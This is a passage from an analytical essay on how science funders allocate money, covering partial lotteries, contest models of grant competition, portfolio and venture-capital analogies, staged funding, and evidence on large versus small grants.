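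A lottery among all applicants would lose far more citations. The loss would be about half if the same relation held for rejected applications, which is a large extrapolation. So the evidence that reviewers can't rank good proposals doesn't justify doing without reviewers.

### The cost of competing

A lottery can also save researchers' time. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a grant competition as a contest in which scientists pay to enter by giving up research. In their model, a scientist with an idea of value v chooses the strength x of her proposal so as to maximise

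(v₀ + v)η(x) − (1 − k)c(v, x).

Here η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins, and c(v, x) is the research she gives up to write it. She recovers a share k of that research because writing sharpens her ideas. v₀ covers rewards, such as promotion, that benefit her but not science. A strong proposal takes less work to write if the idea is good, so proposals help the funder find good ideas.

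In the simplest case, reviewers judge perfectly, and winners must write proposals so strong that the best of the losers would not find it worthwhile to match them. When there are many grants, that loser's idea is much less valuable than most of the winners' ideas, so the winners don't have to work very hard. When there are few, the loser's idea is nearly as good, and the winners must work so hard on their proposals that they give up almost as much research as the grant makes possible.

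We can calculate the result from Gross and Bergstrom's main assumptions about ideas and costs, under which the best idea is worth 1 and the worst 0.25. The figures below assume perfect reviewers and no private rewards.

| Funding method | Average value of a funded idea | Research given up per funded idea | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competition, 45% win | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Competition, 15% win | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
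| Competition, 1% win | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Lottery, 45% qualify and 15% win | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The lottery funds less valuable ideas than a competition with the same number of grants, but its net gain is over 50% higher. Each qualifying scientist has only a one in three chance of winning, so it is worth spending only a third as much effort on the proposal. Private rewards make competition even worse. If the private reward, v₀, is 0.25, scientists in a competition that funds 15% of them give up research worth 0.85 for every funded idea worth 0.81, so science would be better off without the competition.

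Gross and Bergstrom chose these numbers to illustrate the argument and didn't fit them to data, so they don't measure any real programme. Real competitions waste less than the table suggests, because reviewers' mistakes reduce the benefit of extra polish and scientists can send rejected proposals to other funders. Still, some evidence supports the model. In a survey of leading US universities, faculty spent 19% of their research time preparing proposals. The model also predicts that a shorter form won't save much time, because effort depends on how much a grant is worth and how many there are. When an Australian funder halved the length of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them than before.

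The model's results also depend on the best idea being worth only four times as much as the worst. Suppose instead that values are heavy-tailed, with the number of ideas worth at least v falling in proportion to 1/v². With perfect reviewers and no private rewards, the research given up is then always a third of the value funded, however few grants there are. A competition that funds 15% of scientists would have about 1.7 times the net gain of the lottery in the table. For breakthroughs, the case for a lottery therefore depends mainly on how badly reviewers judge the best ideas. If they can identify even a few of the extreme ones, the funder should fund those without a draw.

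### Lotteries in use

Several funders now use partial lotteries, including the Volkswagen Foundation, the British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand. Most funders that use them enter every proposal above a quality threshold in the draw, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

The Swiss National Science Foundation makes more limited use of lotteries. It first tried them for postdoctoral fellowships, and since 2021 it has allowed panels to draw lots when they can't choose between proposals. Statisticians working with its data modelled how uncertain each proposal's rank was and recommended a draw only among proposals that couldn't be clearly placed above or below the funding line. In one set of Swiss decisions that Wang examined, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the line.

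In 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation began using a draw in Experiment!, its programme for daring ideas. A jury chose some of the winners, and the foundation drew others at random from the remaining proposals that met its standard. The British Academy began a trial of a similar draw for its small research grants in 2022, and has since reported that the awards reached a more diverse group of researchers. But a new procedure can change who applies as well as who wins, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the draw.

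Funders can also hold the lottery first, so that reviewers read only the applications it selects. A German study cited in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) found that a lottery before peer review was associated with a higher share of women and a lower estimated economic cost. This order saves reviewers the most work, but it may eliminate the best proposal before anyone has read it.

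The results from these programmes concern diversity, cost and acceptance. They can't show whether lotteries produce more breakthroughs, which would take a very large trial to test. If 1% of grants chosen by ranking led to a breakthrough and a lottery raised this to 1.2%, a funder would need roughly 40,000 grants in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

### Objections and replies

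Critics worry that lotteries throw away real information. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* points out that when every acceptable proposal enters the same draw, a proposal can win while a clearly better one loses. Funding the best proposals directly and keeping the draw narrow largely avoids this problem. Gross and Bergstrom consider a lottery with several tiers, in which better proposals have a higher chance of winning. It wastes more effort than a simple lottery but less than a full competition.

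A lottery might also make a funder seem less legitimate, since taxpayers and scientists expect public money to go to the best work. But Wang reports that applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured the draw by about two to one, although people who strongly dislike lotteries may not have applied. Scientists more generally reject pure lotteries but accept a draw after peer review has removed weak proposals. A draw is also a more honest way to settle close calls than a ranking that another panel would have reversed. Much of the harm from early rejection comes from people who stop applying. Applicants who know they lost by chance may be more willing to try again, but nobody has yet shown that lotteries have this effect.

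The third worry is that applicants will put in too little effort. Careful planning can improve a project, and if applications are easier to write, reviewers may have more of them to read. A funder can limit both problems by setting a demanding threshold and allowing each person one entry. Generative AI may cause similar problems for ordinary competitions, because it makes polished proposals easier to write. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, reviewers can identify good ideas from proposals only because bad ideas are harder to write up well. If AI removes that difference, reviewers will learn less about an idea from a well-written proposal, and funders will have to rely more on track records, interviews or chance.

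A lottery lets a funder measure how much its grants help. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so any systematic gap between their later results must come from the award. A funder that keeps every proposal's original score can also check whether higher-scoring proposals in the lottery did better within each group. If they did, the panel can rank proposals more finely than the funder assumed, and the next lottery should cover a narrower range of scores.

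## What portfolio theory and venture investing imply

Funders can use a lottery to choose between applicants whom reviewers can't rank, but they still have to decide how many grants to give and how large to make them. Investors face a similar decision when they divide money among companies. People who want to spread research money widely often borrow arguments from portfolio theory, the mathematics of combining investments, and from venture capital, the business of buying shares in young companies.

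### Two reasons to spread money

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how investors can reduce risk by holding many different assets. Suppose someone divides money equally among n assets, each with variance σ², and the returns of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the whole portfolio's return is then

variance = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the risk that the assets share. If the assets have equal expected returns, the portfolio's expected return stays the same. Someone saving for retirement benefits from the lower risk, because losing half their savings would hurt more than gaining the same amount would help.

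A funder that wants as many discoveries as possible has less reason to care about variance. If it gives 100 grants that each have a 1% chance of leading to a breakthrough, the expected number of breakthroughs is one, whether the projects are independent or all rely on the same theory being right. If they are independent, there is a 37% chance of no breakthroughs. If they all rely on the same theory, there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100. Variance still matters somewhat, because an agency could lose its budget after a long run of failures, and 100 breakthroughs from one theory would probably overlap. But reducing variance is a weak reason to fund people with worse prospects.

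Heavy tails provide a different reason to spread money, and a distribution can have high variance without them, as Daniel and Todd point out. Suppose the value of a researcher's results follows a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x ≥ 1.

The tail exponent, α, is smaller when extreme results are more common. The best of n independent draws typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α). If α is 2, the median best result is about 12 from 100 draws and about 24 from 400, so quadrupling the pool doubles it. If results followed a bell curve, the same increase would raise it only from about 2.5 to 2.9 standard deviations above average.

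With a fixed budget, a larger pool also means less money for each person. If results are proportional to the square root of a researcher's funding, spreading the same money over four times as many people halves what each can achieve, which exactly cancels the doubling. More generally, if results are proportional to funding raised to the power γ, the best result grows in proportion to n^(1/α − γ). Spreading money raises the best result only if 1/α is greater than γ, which happens when tails are heavy or extra money soon stops helping. This also assumes that the funder can't tell the candidates apart. If it could, it would search widely but fund only the best.

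Returns to innovation are very uneven. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) cites Scherer and Harhoff (2000) for the finding that the median return is low but the variance is very high. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) studied 1,808 early investments made through AngelList, a platform that connects investors with start-ups. Returns on the investments that made money followed a power law with a tail exponent of about 1.3, so the best return in a pool four times as large would typically be 2.9 times as high. There is no comparable estimate for scientific breakthroughs, and Daniel and Todd warn that it is hard to tell a power law from a log-normal distribution using real data.

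### Dividing a budget

A funder gets the most expected output from a fixed budget by dividing it so that the last dollar given to each researcher adds the same amount. If another dollar would add more to one researcher's expected output than to another's, moving some money to the first researcher would raise the total.

Suppose researcher i has quality qᵢ and receives money mᵢ, and output is qᵢ√mᵢ. The gain from the last unit is then about

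qᵢ / (2√mᵢ).

This is equal for everyone when money is proportional to quality squared, so someone twice as good should receive four times as much. Now suppose a funder has 100 units to divide among ten researchers of quality 2 and ninety of quality 1:

| Plan | Each of the ten | Each of the ninety | Total output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fund only the ten | 10 | 0 | 63 |
| Equal shares | 1 | 1 | 110 |
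| Best division | 3.08 | 0.77 | 114 |

Funding only the ten strongest researchers loses almost half the possible output, even though they are twice as good as everyone else, while equal shares lose less than 4%. The ten should get more than an equal share, but the tenth unit of money given to each of them adds much less than the first unit given to another researcher.

The best way to divide money among researchers depends on how quickly returns diminish. If a researcher's output is proportional to their quality times their funding to the power γ, the best division gives each researcher funding in proportion to their quality to the power 1/(1 − γ). A researcher twice as good as a colleague would then get about 2.4 times as much money when γ is 0.2, but 32 times as much when γ is 0.8. If returns don't diminish at all (γ = 1), the best researcher should get all the money.

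Fixed costs favour concentration. Suppose nobody can work on less than 5 units, perhaps because that is the cost of one assistant and basic equipment. The funder can then support at most twenty people. It does best by giving 5 units each to the ten strongest researchers and ten of the others, which produces a total output of 67. This is only slightly better than funding the ten strongest alone, and far below the 110 that equal shares produce when small grants are usable.

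A set-up cost has a similar effect. If each of n equally good researchers must spend f units before producing anything, a budget B yields a total output of n√(B/n − f). This is highest when n = B/(2f), so doubling the set-up cost halves the number of researchers worth funding. Each funded researcher should receive twice the set-up cost.

### When the funder misjudges quality

The best division above assumes that the funder knows who the ten strongest researchers are. Suppose a panel names ten people, but only five of them are among the ten strongest. Those it names then have an average quality of 1.5, and the others about 1.06. Equal shares still produce 110. If the funder trusts the panel completely and uses the division from the table, expected output falls to 109.6. If the funder allows for the panel's mistakes, it should give those named about twice as much as the others instead of four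 times as much. That yields 110.8, less than 1% more than equal shares.

The same correction applies to scores. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, a funder should multiply each person's distance from the average by the score's reliability. The earlier estimate of reliability was 0.25 for three reviewers judging only the best fifth of proposals. At that reliability, a proposal that scores 40% above average has an expected quality 10% above average. Under the square-root rule, it should get 21% more money than an average proposal (1.1²), rather than the 96% more that its raw score would suggest (1.4²).

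But a twofold difference in quality may be too small for breakthroughs. In the Q-model, high-Q scientists have a much greater chance of writing an exceptional paper. Suppose the number of papers grows with the square root of funding, and a funder wants as many papers as possible in the top 0.2% by impact. Using the physicists' figures again, we can calculate the best division for different amounts of evidence about Q:

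| Papers used to estimate Q | Money for someone two standard deviations above average, compared with an average scientist | Additional top papers compared with equal shares |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | about 10 times as much | about 20% |
| 5 | about 50 times as much | about 60% |
| 20 | about 160 times as much | about 95% |
| Q known exactly | about 300 times as much | about 120% |

Few people could use 300 times an ordinary grant well, so the square-root rule would break down long before that point, and the true gains would be smaller. Q may also partly reflect advantages that other people would have if they got more money. Still, the table shows why good information is valuable when a funder wants extreme successes. When the funder has only one paper to go on, equal shares do nearly as well as the best division, but with twenty papers they produce only about half as many top papers as the best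 division does.

### How well investors pick

Venture capitalists have a strong incentive to pick well. The average firm considers about 200 companies and invests in four, according to figures cited by Lyonnet and Stern (2025).

Even so, most venture investments disappoint. Kerr and colleagues examined American start-ups that first received early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of the gross return. Google was one of the great successes. Two firms each invested $12.5 million in it in 1999, but a partner at a third firm reportedly turned down an invitation to meet its two founders in the garage where they worked.

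Kerr and colleagues also obtained records from a successful venture firm whose partners had scored each company when they first invested in it. The scores correlated with the eventual return at only 0.1, and companies that did extremely well had received much the same scores as those that failed.

The partners had already turned down most of the companies they saw, and this range restriction hides some of their skill. If a firm invested in the top 2% of companies by score, and scores and returns followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.1 between the two among its investments would correspond to about 0.29 among all the companies it considered. Like a grant panel, such a firm could reject weak companies but would struggle to rank the finalists.

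Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, avoided this problem by studying ideas before anyone had selected them. They used a free mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which accepted almost every venture that applied. Staff summarized each idea in a standard format, and experienced entrepreneurs and executives said whether they wanted to work on it. The founders never learned how many had said yes, and each venture started with two to four mentors regardless of the number. The answers were therefore unlikely to affect a venture's outcome, whereas a grant or an investment would.

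Among 652 ventures, those that drew one standard deviation more interest from mentors were 3.8 percentage points more likely to reach the market, against a base rate of 22.4%. Much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry. Scott and colleagues suggest that combining many different opinions mattered more than specialist knowledge.

The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), covers 537 ventures and 251 experts. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, websites, mobile apps or business software. This is somewhat encouraging for research funders, because the ideas the experts could judge were closer to research. But the earlier version counted any venture with regular sales as a success, and recognising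 ordinary successes doesn't show the experts could have spotted an outlier.

Older evidence also suggests that experts can screen ideas. Åstebro and Koehler studied 559 inventions that experts at an inventors' advice service had assessed on 37 characteristics. The experts' forecasts ranked the inventions accurately by their chance of reaching the market. Scott and colleagues note that in similar research on Canadian inventions, the inventors saw their ratings, so a bad rating may have led some to give up.

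Averaging experts' opinions could also hide useful information. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* reports that start-ups were more likely to succeed when judges at venture competitions disagreed about them, especially if the start-ups' ideas were unusual. Wang found no such advantage for conference papers that one reviewer liked far more than the others did. This may be because a start-up profits from an idea its competitors have dismissed, whereas a paper gains little from other scientists' doubts.

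### Backing everything credible

Investors who find it hard to recognise the biggest winners could buy a little of everything. Othman simulated managers who each picked ten of AngelList's 1,808 investments at random. An equal investment in all 1,808 would have beaten 66% of these managers before fees and 74% after.

The managers chose at random, so their average return before fees was the same as the return from buying everything. Most of them did worse than that because the few who happened to hold the biggest winners raised the average. Suppose one of 100 start-ups returns 100 times its investment and the rest return nothing. A manager who picks ten at random has a 90% chance of losing everything and a 10% chance of getting back ten times the money. Someone who buys all 100 gets their money back, which is better than 90% of managers do but the same as the managers' average. For a funder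 that cares about the total number of discoveries, Othman's result is therefore mostly another argument about variance.

AngelList also benefits from broad investment. It takes 20% of the profit on each successful deal, and it had proposed that American regulators let ordinary people invest in broad start-up funds. Othman's fee assumptions favour broad investment somewhat, because the imaginary managers paid an additional 10% of their capital in management fees.

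*Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019) made a stronger claim about seed investments, usually the first outside money a start-up raises. Its simulations suggested that fewer than 10% of investors would beat an equal investment in every credible deal over ten years, even if they had some skill. In an interview, *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (Kauffman Fellows, 2019), Othman added that any selective strategy short of perfect foresight would eventually lose to buying everything. That would be plausible if the tail exponent were below 1, because average returns would then have no limit and missing a single winner could outweigh any number of good choices. But his 2020 estimate of 1.3, which includes some later rounds, implies a finite average, in which case a skilled investor could win in the long run. In September 2026 he published a post called "The Impossibility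 of 'Indexing' Seed", so he may no longer hold his 2019 view.

Some investors moved partway towards this strategy as starting a company became cheaper. Kerr and colleagues report estimates that, in some internet and software fields, firms that once cost $5 million to set up could be started for under $50,000 a decade later. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) describes how venture capitalists responded with an approach called "spray and pray". They gave a little money and limited guidance to more start-ups, and abandoned more of them after early tests. An early draft of the paper, *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (2013), associates the approach with young and unproven founders.

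Ewens and colleagues found that the change disproportionately increased investment in technologies whose prospects become clear quickly and cheaply. Complex technologies with expensive, less informative tests made up a smaller share. A research funder that gave only small grants might similarly get more computer modelling and fewer new instruments, even if it had no preference between them.

### Investors who keep winning

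*The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2017) cites a study that found a correlation of nearly 0.5 between the returns of successive funds run by the same private equity firm, and nearly 0.7 for venture capital funds. Mutual funds, which mainly buy shares that anyone can buy, show almost no such persistence. Luck alone would not make investors' success persist, and the obvious explanation is that some venture capitalists are better at picking companies or helping them grow.

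Nanda and colleagues tested this with data on individual investments. They counted how many of each firm's first five investments went public, meaning the company sold shares on the stock market for the first time. Each additional one that did predicted a 13% higher rate of going public among the firm's next 50 investments. About half of this persistence came from firms continuing to invest in the same regions and industries.

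The rest didn't seem to come from skill. Firms whose first investments did well had mostly been in the right place at the right time, since other firms' investments in the same state, industry and year had also done well. Their later choices of industries and regions were no better than other firms', and with experience their results moved towards the average. But, as with the Matthew effect in science, early success gave them a better reputation, which attracted founders and other investors. They could then join more promising deals at later stages, when companies were easier to judge.

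*Are Some Angels Better than Others?* (Karlsen, Kisseleva and colleagues, 2024) found more support for skill. It used Norwegian tax records to follow angel investors, private individuals who put their own money into start-ups. More than a third of the investments that could be followed to the end were total losses, but the top 1% returned fifty times the money invested, and the average investment doubled it. Lasting differences between investors accounted for around 40% of the variance in returns. Some of that could be chance because there were so few investments per person, though the differences remained clear among repeat investors.

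The better investors tended to know the industry, have ties to the founder or sit on the company's board. Karlsen and colleagues couldn't see which companies the investors had turned down, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of picking good companies from the effect of helping them. If help explains much of the better investors' success, research funders should not expect to match it by copying those investors' selection criteria.

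### Where the comparison with science fails

Investors measure success by return, which depends on the price they paid. If everyone agrees that a start-up is promising, its price rises, and it can succeed without earning its investors an unusual return. Othman (2025), in *Are "Consensus" Seed Rounds Better?*, found that the most expensive seed rounds did only a little better than the rest, disputing the data company PitchBook's finding that they did much better. Investors may therefore be better at predicting which companies will succeed than which will be profitable to buy. Research grants have no market price, and a strong applicant often costs about the same as a weak one, so a funder can gain from an obvious sign of quality that would be worthless to an investor.

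Investors also own part of what they fund, so the firm that turned down Google earned nothing from its success, whereas a science funder that rejected Karikó could still benefit from mRNA vaccines. The loss to society from missing a good researcher depends on whether the work would be done anyway. If another funder would support the same work with probability s, a grant adds only about q(1 − s) of the researcher's output, and the allocation rule should use this figure.

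For example, suppose a famous scientist has quality 2 and a 60% chance of getting the money elsewhere, while an unknown one has quality 1 and a 10% chance. Their effective qualities are 0.8 and 0.9. Under the square-root rule, the unknown scientist should receive about 27% more money. The chance that another group will make the same discovery at about the same time reduces the value of a grant in the same way.

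Research can also be worth funding when no investor would back it, because others share the benefits. A company can't charge everyone who uses a new theorem or a better understanding of immune reactions. If a public agency chose projects as investors do, for their potential to make large private profits, it would neglect some of the work that most needs public money.

Research funders also get feedback more slowly than venture investors. A start-up that needs more money must soon show investors that its product works or that people will buy it. By contrast, Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize 18 years after publishing their first key result. A funder that waits so long to learn whether it chose well can't correct its methods often.

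Science funders could still borrow the idea of choosing projects as a set. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) point out in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that panels usually judge proposals one by one, without deciding how much risk the whole set should contain. A funder could instead reserve part of its budget for risky projects. But rejecting a good proposal to balance the portfolio might seem unfair, and it is hard to know whether projects in distant fields are likely to fail for the same reason. Franzoni and Veugelers think the approach suits programmes with one practical goal, such as those of DARPA, the American defence research agency, which funds competing routes to the same technology.

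Reviewers would also need to report a project's chance of success separately from its value if it succeeds. With a single score, a project with a small chance of a major discovery might deserve the same middling score as one that is almost certain to produce a minor result, even though only the first could lead to a breakthrough.

### Funding in stages

Investors deal with their limited foresight partly by releasing money in stages. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It has an expected loss of $10, so nobody should fund it all at once. But suppose a preliminary test has a 10% chance of a good result, after which the project has a 10% chance of success. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor pays the $110 only after a good result, when the expected profit is $890. A 10% chance of reaching that point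 is worth $89, so the test is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

Venture capitalists tie each round of money to a milestone, such as proof that a technology works. They often bring in a new investor at each round, so that someone without a stake in the earlier decision judges the company. They also stop funding many companies. Among American firms that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997, 75% had closed by 2007, compared with 66% of similar firms without it. But the surviving venture-backed firms employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the survivors in the comparison group employed two thirds as many as theirs had. Much of the difference could be due to which firms investors chose and how they helped them. The Howard Hughes investigators showed a similar pattern, producing more failures as well as more hits.

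A funder could similarly begin with many small grants and give larger ones to the most promising projects. Suppose 5% of projects would succeed if completed, each costs 10 units in full, and the budget is 100. The table shows how many successes a funder could expect if it gave every project a first grant and completed those that passed a review:

| First stage | Projects started | Expected successes |
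|---|---:|---:|
| None: fund projects in full | 10 | 0.50 |
| Costs 1 unit; 80% of future successes and 20% of failures pass | 33 | 1.30 |
| Costs 1 unit; 50% of future successes and 40% of failures pass | 22 | 0.54 |
| Costs 5 units; 80% of future successes and 20% of failures pass | 16 | 0.65 |

A cheap and informative first stage more than doubles the number of successes, even though it stops one in five of the projects that would have succeeded. Most of the gain disappears if the review is unreliable or the first stage costs half as much as the whole project. Franzoni and Veugelers say that expensive equipment and unclear milestones are common in the natural sciences, which is probably why funders have rarely used staging.

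Funding research in stages suits some fields better than others. Kerr and colleagues explain that a biotechnology company can run a first experiment that raises a drug's estimated chance of becoming a major product from 0.1% to 5%, and then sell the project to a larger company. This works because the buyer can check the result and a patent protects the idea. A chemist could use a first grant to find out whether a reaction works, but a historian of science or a pure mathematician may have no comparable test.

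Staging can also help a funder learn about researchers. Since estimates of Q become much more reliable over the first few papers, a funder could start with fairly equal grants and concentrate its money as evidence accumulates. But citations take years to arrive, so the funder would also need to look directly at what each researcher had learned.

The main danger is that researchers choose safe work to pass the review. Franzoni and Veugelers cite a study of the NIH's main grant which found that projects whose first results reflected greater risk-taking were 4% to 9.5% less likely to win renewal. Such a review would save money partly by removing the projects most likely to produce surprising results. Reviewers could reduce the danger by asking whether the first grant answered an important question, even if the answer was no, and by letting researchers whose project failed apply with another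 idea.

Funders also need to reserve enough money for the second stage. Venture capitalists worry that a sound company may fail because nobody is investing when it next needs money, and a researcher could face the same problem if an agency's budget fell after the first grant. Reserving money for later grants means starting fewer projects, but an agency that can't continue the successful ones loses most of the benefit of testing them.

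Someone must also be willing to make the first grants. Between 1990 and 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its programme directors fund high-risk research without outside review. Franzoni and Veugelers report that an evaluation found the programme highly successful at producing transformative science, yet the directors regularly spent only a small part of the money available. An agency that wants more small, risky grants may therefore need to require its staff to spend a minimum amount on them.

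## Few large grants or many small ones

Testing projects in stages saves money, but a funder must still decide how many researchers to support at once. The case for supporting only a few rests partly on the claim that a small elite has done nearly all the work that later science builds on. If that is true, a funder might be able to drop most other researchers without slowing science.

### Whether science needs its ordinary contributors

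The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of astonishingly mediocre people. The idea that top research depends on a large body of modest work is called the Ortega hypothesis. The rival Newton hypothesis is named after Isaac Newton's remark that he saw further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the Ortega hypothesis in 1972. According to the science blog Nintil, they took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked up who had written the work it cited. About 60% of the references were to physicists at nine leading departments, who made up 21% of the profession. Physicists with at least one award made up 26% of the profession and received 70% of the references. Less influential papers relied on the same elite. The Coles tentatively suggested that physics might advance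 just as fast with about half as many new PhDs.

But 40% of the references were to people outside the nine departments. The Coles replied that these people were easier to replace. Few physicists could have done the work of Murray Gell-Mann, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on elementary particles, but many could have done the work of someone he cited once. This doesn't show that science could do without such people as a group, just as being able to replace any one nurse doesn't mean a hospital could do without half of its nurses.

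Michael and Barbara MacRoberts objected that reference lists omit much of what influenced a paper. If a paper combines ten earlier results, later researchers may cite only that paper and leave out the ten earlier ones. Nintil's author suspects that a full count would look even more unequal, because scientists often use famous methods without citing the papers that introduced them. He acknowledges that this is an assumption.

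A much larger study supports the Coles' description of who cites whom. *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) examined papers published in 2003 in four broad fields, including 248,812 in the life sciences, and the earlier papers they cited. In every field, the most cited 1% of papers drew more of their references from the most cited 1% of earlier papers than less cited papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

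To check whether the pattern arose only because authors cite already famous papers, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, whose later citation counts the citing authors could not have known. They found much the same pattern. But the citing authors could still have known which researchers were famous and which topics were popular. A popular topic could produce the pattern by itself, because papers on it cite each other and all receive many citations.

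Stephen Cole changed his mind after he and Garry Meyer followed assistant professors hired by American physics departments between 1963 and 1975, when hiring rose and then fell. Of those hired from 1963 to 1965, 45% received no citations to their work in the two leading physics journals over 11 years, and 25% received at least five in one or more of the periods studied. If departments could have picked out the best candidates, the share whose work was cited should have risen when they hired fewer people, but it stayed about the same. Cole and Meyer concluded in 1985 that scientific advance depends on how many people enter science, and that their data did not support the 1972 suggestion.

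Five citations is a low threshold, so the study doesn't show that breakthroughs grow in proportion to the number of scientists. The share may also have stayed steady because some of the most talented students chose other careers when jobs became scarce, which would have offset any improvement in selection. The Coles themselves raised this possibility in 1972. Under either explanation, cutting the number of posts would have lost good physicists as well as unproductive ones.

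Knowing afterwards which researchers wrote the important papers therefore doesn't show that a funder could have left out the others beforehand. Imagine 1,000 new researchers, of whom 250 will go on to write all the important papers. If a funder drops 500 of the 1,000 at random at the start, it will lose about 125 of those 250. Even with a test that puts 70% of the important researchers in the half it keeps, it will lose 75. A related problem is that top papers cite some work of medium impact, and Bornmann and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without it.

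Drug development provides a more direct test. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy describes a study of grants that would have been at risk if the NIH's budget had been 40% smaller. Of the new drugs approved this century, 14 have patents that directly acknowledge support from these grants, and more than half of all the new drugs have patents that cite at least one paper the grants funded. A citation doesn't prove that a drug depended on the paper, and another funder might have paid for the work. But the result makes it hard to argue that funders could drop their lower-ranked grants without loss.

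### What a larger grant buys

To measure how quickly returns diminish in practice, researchers can fit a power rule like the one used earlier,

I = aFᵇ,

where I is a researcher's scientific impact, F is funding, and a and b are constants estimated from data. Returns diminish if b is below 1 and increase if it is above 1.

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, estimated b for 374 university researchers who held grants from Canada's main funder of natural science and engineering. This funder traditionally gave small grants to most applicants, so its grantees vary more in ability than those of a highly selective agency. The table shows the estimates of b for different measures of impact:

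| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of papers in roughly the top 5% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

If b is 0.57, doubling a grant is associated with about 48% more citations for the researcher's best paper (2^0.57 ≈ 1.48). Returns diminished most clearly for the number of highly cited papers. For total citations, none of the three estimates differed clearly from 1, so returns could also be constant. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers on any measure.

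Fortin and Currie then compared one researcher who had twice the average funding with two who each had an average grant. The better-funded researcher's most-cited paper was expected to get 58% more citations than that of one researcher with an average grant, but 14% fewer than the most-cited paper from the pair. This implies that adding a second researcher raised the expected citations of the top paper by about 84% (1.58/0.86 ≈ 1.84), compared with 58% for doubling one researcher's funding. When results vary this much between researchers, funding another one can improve the best result more than giving the first a larger grant.

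The comparison assumes that the second researcher is as good as the first, but a funder that wants to support more people must choose them from those it currently rejects, who may be weaker. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if someone's grant changed. If panels give larger grants to better researchers, the estimated effect of money is too high, and returns diminish even faster than estimated. If larger grants go to more expensive kinds of research, the estimated effect is too low. Fortin and Currie followed the same people over time and found no evidence that increasing their grants led them to publish more. Following the same people removes the effect of fixed differences between researchers, but new money may take longer than four years to affect publications.

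The evidence from the United States involves much larger sums. Michael Lauer ran the NIH's programme for funding outside researchers from 2015 and left the agency in 2025, according to Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*. The blog Fundermental describes his analysis of how a project's citations rose with its funding. For studies without human subjects, the gains tailed off markedly at around $1 million. Lauer concluded that the best way to find transformative discoveries was to "fund as many scientists as possible".

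That conclusion goes further than his evidence, because the analysis measured citations, not transformative discoveries. Extra money can also still help after returns tail off. If b is 0.5, the last dollar given to someone with $1 million adds half as much as the last dollar given to an equally able person with $250,000. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* reproduces later estimates of how much individual NIH investigators achieve with additional money. One version measures impact by an investigator's most influential paper, which is closer to measuring breakthroughs than an average is, but still depends on citations.

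Jon Lorsch, then director of the NIH institute that funds basic medical science, reported a similar pattern for an investigator's total NIH funding. According to Fundermental, productivity and impact rose only slowly above about $250,000 to $300,000 and fell above about $750,000. Mongeon (2016) followed 12,720 researchers in Québec and also found diminishing returns. The best-funded researchers did not stand out in either output or impact.

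### Small grants and new topics

Citations may undervalue new ideas, so Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, measured whether grants led to emerging topics instead. They matched 182,810 Japanese grants in medicine and the life sciences to the subject terms that librarians attach to papers. A term counted as emerging if its use was growing faster than 95% of terms. It counted as highly successful if, ten years later, it appeared at least ten times as often as it had at first and more than 100 times in all. "Apoptosis", the term for programmed cell death, met this standard in 1991, 11 years before research on the subject won a Nobel Prize.

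Researchers with larger grants generally published more papers with emerging terms. But grants under 5 million yen (about $45,000 at 110 yen to the dollar) produced the most such papers per yen. Researchers published more papers with highly successful terms after receiving grants of up to 50 million yen, but fewer after receiving larger ones. Ohniwa and colleagues concluded that the most efficient way to produce new topics is to give many small grants, including to people without outstanding records.

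The per-yen result has a serious flaw. The researchers counted everything a grantee published in the six years after a grant began, then divided it by the size of that grant alone. If someone would have published 20 papers with emerging terms anyway, a grant of 2 million yen that adds nothing scores ten papers per million yen. A grant of 40 million yen that doubles the person's output scores only one. Small grants can look far more effective because other money paid for most of the work.

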